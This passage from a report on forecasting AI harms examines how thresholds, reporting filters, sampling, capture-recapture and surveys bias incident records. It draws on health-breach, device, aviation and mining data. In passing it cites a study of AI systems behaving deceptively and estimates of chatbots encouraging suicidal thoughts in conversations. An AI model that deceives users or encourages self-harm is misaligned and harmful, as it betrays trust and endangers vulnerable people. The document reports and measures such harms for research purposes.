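In practice, though, a count also needs a floor, since no company will log a harm of five cents. Suppose harms start at $100 and companies count only those above $1,000. If every harm then grows by 50 percent, more incidents pass both the counting floor and the reporting threshold. The count and the number of reports each rise by 84 percent, so the forecaster still can't tell whether harms have become more frequent or larger.

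### Two tiers for health-data breaches

American hospitals, insurers and other health organisations have reported breaches of unsecured patient data under a two-tier rule since 2009. They must tell the people affected within 60 days of discovering a breach, whatever its size. The *Breach Notification Rule* of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) sets the same limit for telling the department about a breach that affects 500 or more people. HHS checks the report with the organisation, then publishes the organisation's name, the number of people affected, the date, the type of breach and where the data were. For a smaller breach, the organisation keeps a log and reports to HHS within 60 days of the end of the year in which it discovered the breach.

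The latest totals, for breaches in 2024, are in HHS's *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information*:

| | 500 or more people | Fewer than 500 people |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches | 663 | 74,299 |
| People affected | 242,908,056 | 340,618 |
| Average per breach | about 366,000 | about 4.6 |
| Most common type | Hacking (81%) | Unauthorised access or disclosure (94%) |
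| Investigations opened | 663 | 2 |

Small breaches made up 99 percent of the total and accounted for about 0.14 percent of the people affected. One ransomware attack, on the payment processor Change Healthcare, accounted for roughly 192 million people. Even without it, small breaches would account for less than 1 percent. Anyone who wanted only the total number of people could have ignored the lower tier. (The number of people is a rough measure of severity, since a stolen record may or may not lead to fraud.)

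The lower tier matters more for frequency. Between 2023 and 2024 the total number of breaches rose from about 69,000 to about 75,000, with small breaches up 9 percent and large ones down 9 percent. Someone who read only the reports of large breaches would have concluded that breaches were becoming rarer.

These figures also allow a rough test of whether a count can stand in for the missing sizes. If an analyst knew only how many breaches fell in each tier and fitted a Pareto distribution starting at one person, the exponent would be about 0.76. The implied average would be about 11 people per small breach, more than twice the true figure. A likely reason is that the two tiers contain different kinds of event, while both the truncated and the censored likelihoods assume that small and large losses come from the same distribution. Most small breaches are mishaps such as a test result sent to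 the wrong patient, and most large ones are attacks on computer systems.

HHS can publish the true figure because it collects more than a count of small breaches. According to HHS's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions*, an organisation may submit all its small breaches on one day but must complete a separate notice for each. When organisations asked to send a spreadsheet instead, HHS agreed that the process might be burdensome for some and said it was considering alternatives, according to its response reproduced in the law firm Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*. HHS publishes full entries for the large breaches and, for the small ones, yearly totals of breaches and people affected. An AI regulator could get most of the benefit by asking each company for two numbers, the count of small harms and their estimated total cost.

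### Quarterly counts of device malfunctions

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a scheme closer to a bare count. Makers of medical devices must report each death or serious injury separately. Since 2018, they have been able to report certain malfunctions in quarterly summaries, as FDA's *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program* describes. Each summary gives the total number of malfunctions for one combination of brand, model and type of problem. The summaries appear in the FDA's public database.

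Those labels make a count much more useful and take little extra work to record. If AI companies tallied small harms by model and type of failure, an agency could notice that 40 companies had each lost $6,000 to the same fault, even if none of them had filed a full report. A forecaster could also fit separate curves to different kinds of failure. An undivided count would not show, for example, that hacking accounted for about 1 percent of reports of small health breaches but 23 percent of the people affected.

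An earlier FDA programme shows what can go wrong when the lower tier is secret and its limits are loose. From 1999 to 2019, device makers with exemptions filed summaries that the public could not see. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* found that they reported more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions this way in 2017. The FDA eventually released more than 6 million such reports. According to ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*, breast implant makers had used summaries to conceal thousands of apparent injuries. Later disclosures raised that number to more than 350,000. Patients and surgeons would have wanted these injuries described. A count of small AI harms would need a firm rule about which harms it may include, and someone outside the company would need access to the totals.

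### Investigating a random sample

A regulator could estimate the sizes of small harms by investigating a random sample of them. In the running example, the losses between $1,000 and $10,000 have an average of about $2,120 and a standard deviation of about $1,490. Fifty investigations would estimate that average with a standard error of about $205. Multiplying by the 968 small incidents gives a total of about $2.05 million, with a standard error of about $0.2 million. Adding the $949,000 from the large reports gives a total of about $3 million for the year, with a standard error of about 7 percent. This method doesn't assume that losses follow a Pareto curve or any other particular distribution.

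Sampling works well below the threshold because no loss there can exceed $10,000, so missing any one of them matters little. It would work badly above the threshold, where one incident can outweigh all the others. At ten working days per investigation, as assumed earlier, the 32 large incidents and the 50 sampled ones would take one investigator a little over three years, compared with 40 years for all 1,000. The sample could also be spread over the whole year, whereas companies that had to log everything for one month might be unusually careful that month.

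The regulator would have to draw the sample itself, because companies could choose flattering cases. Companies would therefore have to keep enough information about each incident for an investigator to find it again, not just a count. The health-data rule already requires organisations to keep records of small breaches for six years and show them to HHS on request. But HHS opened investigations into only two small breaches from 2024, and The HIPAA Journal's *OCR Reports to Congress on HIPAA Compliance and Data Breaches in 2024* adds that HHS began none of the audits that the law requires, so even a random sample of 200 would be a large change.

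Sampling is much less effective at finding large harms that companies have wrongly filed as small. If all 50 sampled incidents were small, as many as 55 of the 968 could still be large at the 95 percent confidence level, which is more than the 32 that companies reported. To rule out misfiling on that scale, the regulator would need a bigger sample or some sign of which cases to suspect, such as a rise in a company's count of small harms just as its reports of large ones stop.

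### Sorting, units and detection

Companies have reasons to report a large harm as a small one. A health organisation that reports a breach as affecting 499 people avoids a public listing and an almost certain investigation. HHS publishes only totals for breaches affecting fewer than 500 people, so outsiders can't check whether suspiciously many are reported just below that threshold.

The errors that outsiders can see go in the opposite direction. An organisation that hasn't finished counting often enters 500 or 501 as a placeholder. *Still in the dark* (Dissent, 2024), an article on DataBreaches.net, found 34 reports from 2023 and 54 from 2024 that still had one of these figures in November 2024. Redwood Coast Regional Center in California reported 500 people in May 2024 and changed the figure to 24,937 about six months later. Change Healthcare also first reported 500 people.

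Placeholders leave the count of large incidents correct but make the tail look too light. In the estimator for a truncated Pareto distribution, a placeholder at exactly the threshold adds one to the number of reports and nothing to the sum of logarithms. If three of the 32 reports in the running example were placeholders of $10,000, the estimated exponent would rise from 1.5 to about 1.66. A better reporting form would let the company enter "above the threshold, size not yet known", which a statistician can treat as censored data. This works only if the unfinished cases are otherwise typical, which they may not be, since losses from the largest breaches may well take longest to count.

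The count also depends on an agreed unit. When a breach at a supplier affects many hospitals, HHS requires only one report, which the supplier can make for all of them. Suppose a billing company exposes 40 patients at each of 30 clinics. If the billing company reports for everyone, the record shows one large breach of 1,200 people, but if the clinics report separately, it shows 30 small ones. AI companies would often face this choice, because one model may serve thousands of businesses. A counting rule would have to define the unit as the fault, the customer or the injured person, because counts from companies that used different units could not be compared.

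Finally, companies would still have to find small harms under this compromise, even though they wouldn't have to measure them. A clinic that sends a test result to the wrong patient will often hear about it from that patient, but when a bank's AI system wrongly refuses a loan, the bank and the applicant may never learn of the mistake. To count that refusal, the bank would have to review its decisions, find the wrong ones and establish that the system was responsible, which is much of the work a full report would require. If companies do this more thoroughly for some products or victims than for others, the count will partly reflect where they looked.

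## The case that the threshold is not the main source of bias

A company has to find harms before it can count the small ones or describe the large ones in full, as required. This supports the view that the threshold matters less than everything else that must happen before a harm enters a record. Most of the evidence comes from studies of public AI incident databases.

### Six filters

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) describes a funnel of six stages that a harm must pass through to enter a public database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. Each stage tends to lose harms of a particular kind.

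Detection means that somebody is able to notice the harm. Slow harms often go undetected. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives the examples of growing dependence and subtle persuasion, which rarely produce a single event that anyone could report.

Attribution means recognising that an AI system was responsible, which fraud victims often can't do. According to figures Mengesha and colleagues collected, the FBI received about 62,000 complaints in 2025 about a kind of cryptocurrency scam it associates with AI-generated media. Only about 4,400 investment fraud complaints of any kind mentioned AI.

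Somebody must then record the harm, and the record must survive. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a country where few people speak English and a credit-scoring model penalises residents of certain postcodes. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

A database cannot use even a good record if its owner keeps it private. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searched X for posts about AI systems behaving deceptively, notes that confidentiality may prevent professional developers from sharing transcripts. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, point to people who hide their unauthorized use of AI at work or in their studies. Governments may also suppress reports of incidents connected with terrorism.

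At the capture stage, a database is more likely to pick up reports of sensational or familiar harms, such as deepfake impersonations, than reports of faults in how a company cleaned its data or built its safeguards. Finally, the report must fall within the database's scope. Li and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, another public collection, both define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC also requires it to be sudden. A gradual decline in people's critical thinking would fit neither definition.

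Moderate differences in the chance of passing each stage compound into a large difference in the chance of being recorded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car crash has a 90 percent chance of passing each of the six stages and an unfair loan refusal has a 60 percent chance. The crash enters the record 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶) and the refusal 4.7 percent of the time (0.6⁶). The crash is about eleven times as likely to be recorded, even if the two harms cost the same amount.

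A reporting law can solve much of the problem at the disclosure and capture stages, because the company has to send its report and the agency has to file it. It helps much less with detection and attribution. The argument about filters therefore applies more strongly to databases built from news than to those built from reports required by a well-enforced law.

### Where the entries come from

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that the AI Incident Database held in March 2025. They conclude that people submit only a very small fraction of the AI incidents in the news, and almost exclusively from English-language media. A handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most had submitted one. The most prolific were current or former editors of the database. One prolific submitter said they stopped looking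 for more reports on an incident when the articles contained nothing new or when they ran out of time.

The interests of a few people can affect what the database seems to show. It contained seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues caution that this concentration could reflect sampling bias, since a small team of editors had submitted many of the reports.

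Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that seven contributor names accounted for just over 70 percent of the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024. That slightly exaggerates the concentration, because one of the names was Anonymous, which may stand for many people. The other six supplied about 56 percent, and the largest contributor supplied 23 percent. *The Guardian* supplied more reports than any other newspaper. The pool of contributors has since grown, and Mengesha and colleagues count 123 named ones.

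Agarwal and Nene also found that 47 percent of the incidents in AIAAIC were in the United States. This doesn't prove bias, since Americans may use more AI than most people and so suffer more of its failures. However, *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to US regulators, lists the over-representation of large, English-speaking companies among its limitations. To measure the bias, a researcher needs a list of incidents that doesn't depend on the news.

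### One record, many possible worlds

The filters can be written as a formula. Let f(x) be the true density of harms of size x, and let r(x) be the reporting probability at that size. The density of harms in the record is then

g(x) = f(x) r(x) / ∫ f(u) r(u) du

The integral is the overall chance that an incident enters the record, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. A reporting threshold is the special case in which r(x) jumps from 0 to 1 at d. The integral then equals 1 − F(d), and the formula becomes the conditional density that bank statisticians use to correct for a known threshold.

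A forecaster can learn g(x) from the record but can't separate it into f(x) and r(x). Almost any other severity distribution, f*(x), would produce the same g(x) if the reporting probability were proportional to g(x)/f*(x), provided that this ratio has an upper limit, so that the probability can stay at or below 1. More reports make the estimate of g(x) more precise but don't help separate f(x) from r(x).

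In the earlier example where the chance of being reported rose with the square root of the loss, from 10 percent at $10,000 to 100 percent at $1 million, the recorded losses had an exponent of about 1.0 instead of 1.5. The truncation estimator doesn't correct this. It gives about 1.0 with a threshold of $10,000 and about 1.1 with a threshold of $100,000. The estimator removes the effect of a cut-off, but here the chance of being reported varies with size for all losses below $1 million.

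Suppose the same curve continues downwards, so that a $1,000 loss has a 3 percent chance of entering the record. About 47 of the 1,000 incidents then appear, including only about five of the 32 above $10,000. A forecaster who applied the truncation formulas to those five, with the correct minimum of $1,000, would on average reach these results:

| | Truth | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 1.5 | about 1.0 |
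| Number of incidents | 1,000 | about 47 |
| Mean harm | $3,000 | infinite, at an exponent of 1.0 |
| Average wait for a loss above $10 million | 1,000 years | about 200 years |

The forecast has far too few incidents, but its huge losses come about five times too often. If the forecaster knew r(x), the probability that a loss of size x is reported, they could correct this by counting each report as 1/r(x) incidents. A $10,000 loss would then count as ten incidents and a $250,000 loss as two. But no weighting can account for a kind of harm that has no chance of being recorded.

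The threshold may still exclude more incidents than the filters do. In the original running example, it excludes 968 of the 1,000 incidents, while a filter that blocked half of the remaining 32 would exclude only 16 more. But statisticians know why the 968 are missing and can model their absence. If they don't know why the 16 are missing, even their estimate of the tail becomes unreliable, though a threshold alone would leave it largely unaffected.

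### Measuring harm and exposure separately

One remedy is to stop treating the incident record as the main evidence. Mengesha and colleagues estimate harm and exposure separately from whatever other sources exist, then compare how fast each has grown. Their main case study concerns US users who seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It asks in how many of those conversations the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. The estimate has three steps:

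1. From published user numbers and web traffic, they estimate that weekly US users of all chatbots rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. OpenAI reported that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying that rate to every chatbot gives an exposure of about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
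3. From OpenAI's tests, they infer that about 60 percent of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October. This gives about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harm therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, so the share of these conversations that went badly fell from 60 percent to about 33 percent. By this estimate, chatbots were becoming safer per use, but someone who saw only the incident count would have thought they were becoming more dangerous.

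Mengesha and colleagues use an uncertainty factor of two for harm and 1.5 for exposure. A factor of two means that the true figure probably lies between half and twice the estimate. With these factors, their model gives a weight of 58.6 percent to "mitigating" (more exposure but less harm per use), 31.6 percent to "unclassifiable" and 9.8 percent to "escalating".

The estimate depends more on OpenAI than those weights may suggest. The harm figure is the exposure figure multiplied by the rate of bad responses, so the fall in harm per use comes entirely from the company's test results. OpenAI ran those tests on "challenging" conversations, which may go wrong more often than ordinary ones. The estimate also applies the results to rival products, including companion apps popular with teenagers, and OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80 percent to around 60 percent over the period.

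The method also doesn't measure severity. It counts conversations, and a bad response may be followed by a death or by no injury. For some harms it doesn't show a trend either. Mengesha and colleagues decline to classify wrongful arrests after false face matches, because they found only a few documented cases a year and no full count of police searches.

### Worst-case bounds

A more cautious forecaster can calculate what the record would imply under the worst assumptions about the missing incidents. The economist Charles Manski developed such bounds for incomplete data. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose using them to check whether more automated systems cause harm more often, or whether selective reporting could explain the pattern. They haven't yet calculated any bounds from real incidents.

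The arithmetic is easy for a proportion. Let s be the share of reported incidents that exceed $10,000, and let ρ be the fraction of all incidents that nobody reported. At one extreme none of the missing incidents exceeds $10,000, and at the other they all do, so

(1 − ρ)s ≤ true share ≤ (1 − ρ)s + ρ

In the square-root example, about 10 percent of the 47 reports exceed $10,000, and 95 percent of incidents are missing. The share of all incidents above $10,000 could then be anything from 0.5 to 96 percent, though it is actually 3.2 percent. If only a fifth of incidents were missing, the range would be 8 to 28 percent, which might be narrow enough to use.

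The distance between the bounds always equals ρ, so they are least informative where under-reporting is worst. The forecaster also needs some outside evidence for ρ. Average harm is even harder to bound, because one missing incident could be enormous. The per-loss record gave a range of $1.9 million to $10.6 million for total harm only because the threshold guaranteed that no missing loss exceeded $10,000, and filters don't guarantee any such limit.

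### Overlap between databases

Biologists estimate the number of animals in a forest by catching some, marking them, letting them go and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains the reasoning behind this method, called capture-recapture. If n₁ incidents appear in one list, n₂ in another and n₁₂ in both, the share of the second list that also appears in the first should be close to the first list's share of all incidents. The total is therefore about

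N = n₁ × n₂ / n₁₂

If one database held 300 incidents, another held 200, and 60 appeared in both, the estimated total number of incidents would be 300 × 200 / 60, or 1,000. The calculation assumes that the databases are independent and that every incident is equally likely to enter a given database.

AI databases meet neither condition. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably draw on many of the same news stories, and AIAAIC was among the seven largest submitters to the AI Incident Database. Suppose journalists cover 100 of 1,000 incidents, and two databases each pick up 60 of those, with 36 in common. The formula gives 60 × 60 / 36 = 100, which is the correct number of incidents in the news but excludes the 900 that journalists didn't cover.

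Better versions of the method relax these assumptions and can also estimate the severity of the missing incidents. Zens and Sigman (2026), in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, studied deadly incidents at sea between 2014 and 2025. They divided the sources behind a UN agency's records into four lists: international organisations, governments, charities and the media. Their model sorts incidents into hidden groups, each with its own distribution of deaths and chance of appearing in each list. The model can therefore allow for the possibility that a sinking far from the coast kills many people but attracts few reports.

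| | Recorded | Estimated total (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadly incidents | 1,562 | 2,170 to 2,952 |
| Deaths and disappearances | 25,712 | 31,922 to 41,413 |

The midpoints of those ranges imply about 11 deaths per missing incident, compared with 16.5 per recorded one. Zens and Sigman find that incidents with more deaths are more likely to be recorded. Yet 35 percent of the recorded incidents involved a single death, so the records have no size cutoff. A reporting probability that rises gradually with the number of deaths describes them much better than a threshold does.

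The method still depends on the lists and the model. All four lists come from sources that one monitoring team chose to note, and the team may not have noted every source. If a kind of incident never appears on any list, the model has no data on it. Using the method for AI would require lists that miss different incidents, as court filings, hospital records and insurance claims might. Someone would also need permission to match records of the same incident across those lists.

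Where suitable lists exist, correcting for missing cases can change a comparison as well as a total. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) examines ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among US military personnel at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. Based on known cases, the annual rate was 0.57 per 100,000 among those who had deployed and 0.38 among those who had not. The correction raised these rates to 0.76 and 0.44, which increased the excess among the deployed from 50 percent to 73 percent. A regulator comparing two AI models would have the same problem if one model's customers complained more readily.

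### Asking people directly

Surveys, like NASA's of airline pilots, avoid much of the reporting chain because they don't depend on anyone coming forward. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys, together with company data, for harms that have become very common or are too private or diffuse for people to report. A survey could also supply accounts that the databases lack. Every incident in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none included a child's own account.

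A survey can also estimate the reporting probability. Mengesha and colleagues cite research that found only about 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. The FBI received about 42,000 complaints about the cryptocurrency scams in 2024 and 62,000 in 2025. Multiplying these counts by about 20 gives roughly 850,000 and 1.24 million victims.

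That calculation uses one reporting probability for losses of every size. Someone who has lost $200,000 is probably more likely to complain than someone who has lost $50, in which case multiplying every complaint by 20 would add far too many large losses. The underlying surveys also date from 2005 to 2017, before these scams used generative AI, so they can't show whether victims have since become more willing to complain. A forecaster could estimate r(x) directly from a survey that asked people how much they had lost and whether they had told anyone.

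Surveys don't solve the problems of detection and attribution, because respondents must still know that they suffered a harm and that AI was involved. Surveys also work poorly for rare events. If a harm strikes one person in 100,000 each year, a survey of 10,000 people will probably find nobody who suffered it. Surveys are therefore most useful for the common, smaller harms that journalists ignore, and they can do little to check the tail of the severity distribution.

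### Whether the bias stays the same

Users of incident databases can reply that if a database consistently catches 5 percent of incidents, its count will still double when incidents double. Mengesha and colleagues argue similarly that stable biases cancel out when an analyst compares two periods using the same method.

The algebra is sound, but it requires both the reporting probability and the mix of harms to stay the same. If the mix changes, growth in the size of harms can look like growth in their number, as it did under a threshold. If every harm in the square-root example grows by half, the number of reports rises from about 47 to 58, or 22 percent, even though the chance of reporting a loss of any given size is unchanged.

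*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* tests most directly whether reporting is stable. It compares self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database over 85 months with collision reports from California, where companies testing self-driving cars must report collisions within ten days, whether or not the press covers them. The database had between zero and four incidents a month, while California had as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.123. Allowing for delays of up to six months raised it to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

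The researchers also used each series to sort the months into phases, such as rapid expansion or a steady high level. The phases matched in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance. Only two of the five marked changes in the California series also appeared in the database.

Some disagreement was inevitable, because the database isn't limited to California and a series with so many zeros would follow the collisions loosely even if reporting were perfectly stable. If, for illustration, collisions averaged eight a month with a standard deviation of five, and each had a constant 7.5 percent chance of entering the database, the expected correlation would be about 0.45. The observed figure is well below that, which suggests unstable reporting, different coverage or both. Either would be a problem for a forecaster hoping to read a trend from the database.

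The chatbot case allows a second, rougher test, because Mengesha and colleagues compared their estimate with what two databases contained.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations, estimated from usage and tests | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Harms described in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | 5,000 to 55,000 times |
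| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | nearly 10 times |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor, without duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3 times |

Every row rises, so the databases correctly show an increase, but its size depends almost entirely on how the analyst counts. Two entries from 2025 account for the large increase in the third row. One concerned OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other concerned an assessment of chatbot personas designed to promote harm. Both summarised a pattern across many people, and neither had a counterpart among the 2024 matches.

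Experience in aviation also suggests that press coverage changes over time. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites research showing that news attention per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while such accidents became rarer. Another study it cites found that past accidents help to predict the number of voluntary safety reports in US commercial aviation. If AI incidents work the same way, people would report more ordinary failures after a disaster, even if those failures were no more common.

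For AI, the drift may go in both directions at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that public interest in AI will bring more incidents into the database, while familiarity will make each one less newsworthy. It suggests that growing under-reporting outweighs the added attention by a wide margin, but it doesn't measure either effect. A change in who contributes could also affect the count. If the contributor who had supplied 23 percent of the incidents by May 2024 had stopped and nobody had taken over, new entries might have fallen by about a quarter even if just as many incidents had occurred.

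Analysts can try to adjust for attention. For deepfake incidents, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses Google searches for "deepfake" as a measure of public interest and the popularity of deepfake software as a measure of exposure. The raw count surged in 2023, but the adjusted series changed in March 2022. There is no official count of deepfakes against which to check either date.

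## Whether small incidents show how bad the large ones will be

Even if an agency overcame these filters and recorded every small AI harm, it might still learn little about the large ones. In the running example, adding the 968 small incidents cut the standard error of the Pareto exponent from 0.27 to 0.05, but that improvement depends on all 1,000 losses coming from the same distribution. If small and large harms come from different processes, records of minor chatbot errors may be of little use for estimating how severe AI catastrophes will be, just as records of lost luggage are of little use for estimating the severity of plane crashes.

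"One process" can mean that one severity distribution fits harms of every size, or that the same causes produce small and large harms. The ratio of small to large harms can be steady without common causes. In an office, paper cuts and heart attacks both become more frequent as the staff grows, but preventing paper cuts would not prevent heart attacks. A forecaster can rely on a steady ratio while conditions stay the same, but needs to know about causes to predict what will happen after a company fixes a fault or releases a new model.

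### Heinrich's ratio

Specialists in industrial safety have argued about whether small incidents show how bad large ones will be since 1931, when Herbert Heinrich published *Industrial Accident Prevention*. Heinrich estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. He concluded that minor injuries offer the most valuable clues to the causes of accidents. Many safety managers took this to mean that reducing minor accidents would reduce severe ones in proportion.

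Manuele (2011) points out in *Reviewing Heinrich* that Heinrich's "major" injuries included any case reported to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner, which in practice meant almost anything that needed more than first aid. Heinrich's ratio is therefore an estimate that 329 in 330 accidents fall below an insurer's reporting threshold. It does not show how many of the reported cases end in death. Manuele describes a safety director who thought that one death and 30 injuries with time off work had confirmed the ratio, although all 31 cases would count as major.

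Nobody has been able to check the original data. The co-author of a later edition told Manuele that he and his colleague had only Heinrich's earlier editions to work from. The description of the 330 accidents also changed without explanation. In the first edition they all had the same cause, in the second they were of the same kind, and in the third they also involved the same person. The fourth edition, in 1959, cited a study of more than 5,000 cases. At Heinrich's ratio, over 4,500 of them would have involved no injury, and Manuele doubts that anyone kept that many files on such accidents.

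The idea could still be right. According to *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for Indian hospitals, Frank Bird tested the ratio more than 30 years later on 1,753,498 accidents. *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents* cites a statistical study that supported Heinrich's theory for occupational accidents, and another that built similar pyramids from records of chemical accidents. But critics accept that minor accidents outnumber major ones, and researchers have to follow the same workplaces over time to find out whether the minor ones predict the major ones.

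### Deaths in American mines

*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) studied 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012. Federal rules require mines to report deaths, injuries and certain dangerous events. These mines had 668 fatal years, meaning years in which a mine had at least one death. The paper estimated how much each additional lesser incident in one year multiplied the odds that the next year would be fatal.

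| Type of incident | Number recorded | Multiplier on its own | Multiplier after allowing for hours worked and other incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other injury needing more than first aid | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event with no injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

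When tested separately, all four types of incident predicted deaths, as Heinrich's followers would expect. But a mine where people work more hours tends to have more accidents of every kind. After Yorio and Moore adjusted for hours and for the other incidents, the two most common types of injury no longer had a clear effect, though a modest one could remain. The 95 percent interval for the odds ratio for an injury with lost days runs from 0.99 to 1.02, so 20 more such injuries could multiply the odds of a death by about 0.8 to 1.5.

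More serious injuries were better predictors of deaths. After adjusting for hours worked, mines that lost more than 100 working days to injuries in a year had 2.69 times the odds of a death the next year as mines that lost none. Mines that lost one to 16 days had no higher odds than mines that lost none. Yorio and Moore chose these bands after trying several, which may exaggerate the contrast.

Events that injured nobody also continued to predict deaths. The reporting rules cover events such as roof falls, explosions and fires that burn for half an hour, any of which could have killed someone. Manuele criticizes the triangle but allows a similar exception, that frequent accidents may indicate the potential for severe ones when they involve a powerful source of energy, such as electricity or heavy vehicles. A forecaster might therefore learn more from one roof fall that injures nobody than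 from several minor injuries.

### Different causes and trends

Other research found no discernible association between deaths and the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the number of injuries and illnesses serious enough to record per 200,000 hours worked, or roughly per 100 full-time workers a year. In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) worked with ten construction companies to study 17 years of injury records. They also found that recordable injuries occurred almost entirely at random.

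The stated size of the dataset, more than 3 trillion hours, is hard to believe. That would take about 88 million full-time workers every year, so either the figure is wrong or the data cover far more than ten construction companies.

Chance might also explain much of the result. In one of the paper's examples, a company with seven injuries in 980,000 hours has a rate of 1.4 per 200,000 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 0.69 to 2.95. Another, with 24 injuries in 6 million hours, has a rate of 0.8 and an interval from 0.54 to 1.19. The second company's lower rate could easily be luck. A measure this noisy would often fail to predict deaths even if minor injuries and deaths had the same causes. The finding is a good reason not to judge a company by a few injuries, but it is weaker evidence that the causes differ.

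Insurance claims provide more direct evidence that small and large losses follow different trends. Manuele cites figures for 1999 and 2003 from the National Council on Compensation Insurance, which collects data on American workers' compensation. Claims under $2,000 fell the most. The percentage fall was about a third as large for claims between $10,000 and $50,000, and about a fifth as large for claims above $50,000. If accidents had simply become less common, claims of every size should have fallen by the same proportion. The amounts are in 2003 dollars, but if medical costs rose faster than the inflation adjustment, some claims would have moved into higher bands, which could explain part of the pattern.

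The causes of deaths and minor injuries differ in some workplaces. In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, a former global safety director of General Motors recalls that the hazards killing workers in the late 1980s had nothing to do with those causing sprains and strains. His colleagues struggled to persuade senior managers of this because the managers believed in the triangle. Yorio and Moore cite studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether the causes differ. This may be partly because the answer depends on the hazard. A worker who trips on a cable is far more likely to escape injury than one who falls from the tenth floor, but Heinrich's ratio would give both a 10 in 11 chance.

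### How small losses can distort the tail

A forecaster who fits a single distribution to all losses assumes that one statistical process produced them. That assumption is false in a simulation by Hadley and colleagues, who drew some losses from a lognormal distribution and the rest from a heavy-tailed Burr distribution. With their parameters, the median loss is about 2.0 units for the lognormal and 2.5 for the Burr, so an analyst could hardly tell which distribution produced a loss of 2. But a Burr loss has about a 2.3 percent chance of exceeding 100 units, while a lognormal loss has practically none.

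The many moderate losses made a single fitted Burr distribution match the tail poorly, yet the usual test accepted that distribution in all 50 trials.

A variation on the running example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 incidents come from ordinary mistakes, with a Pareto exponent of 2, and 100 come from a second cause, with an exponent of 1. Losses from both causes start at $1,000. The second cause produces nearly all the losses above $1 million, which occur about once in ten years.

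| What the forecaster fits | Losses used | Estimated exponent | Forecast wait for a loss above $1 million, one standard error either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| One curve to every loss | 1,000 | 1.82 | 190 to 420 years |
| One curve to losses above $10,000 | 19 | 1.31 | 6 to 88 years |
| A separate curve to the second cause | 100 | 1.00 | 5 to 20 years |

The forecast from all 1,000 losses has a narrow range but is badly wrong, because including the ordinary mistakes moves the estimated exponent towards 2. The forecast from the 19 large losses has a very wide range, but that range includes the true wait of ten years. The third forecast is the best, and 90 of the 100 losses it uses are below $10,000. Small incidents can improve a forecast of large ones if the record shows which small incidents have the same cause as the large ones.

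If the record doesn't show causes, the usual remedy is to fit the body and the tail separately. The forecaster chooses a level u and joins two curves there:

f(x) = (1 − φ) × b(x) / B(u), for x ≤ u

f(x) = φ × t(x), for x > u

Here φ is the share of losses above u, b is the density of the body, a distribution suited to ordinary losses, and B(u) is the probability that a loss drawn from the body distribution is at most u. The tail density, t, starts at u and is usually a generalised Pareto, as in the peaks-over-threshold method. Small losses determine the shape of the body, and their number helps determine φ, but they don't affect the shape of the tail.

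Hadley and colleagues compared nine types of model on 100 simulated histories, each 50 years long, by scoring their forecasts of the worst quarter of annual losses. The joined model that beat the single Burr on the mixture data scored best. It was also the closest of the nine to the process that generated the losses, so the comparison favoured it somewhat.

Separate fitting works less well if losses from two causes still overlap above u. In the invented example, nine of the 19 losses above $10,000 are ordinary mistakes, so the estimated tail is still too light. Raising u to $100,000 would remove nearly all the ordinary mistakes but leave only about one loss a year to fit.

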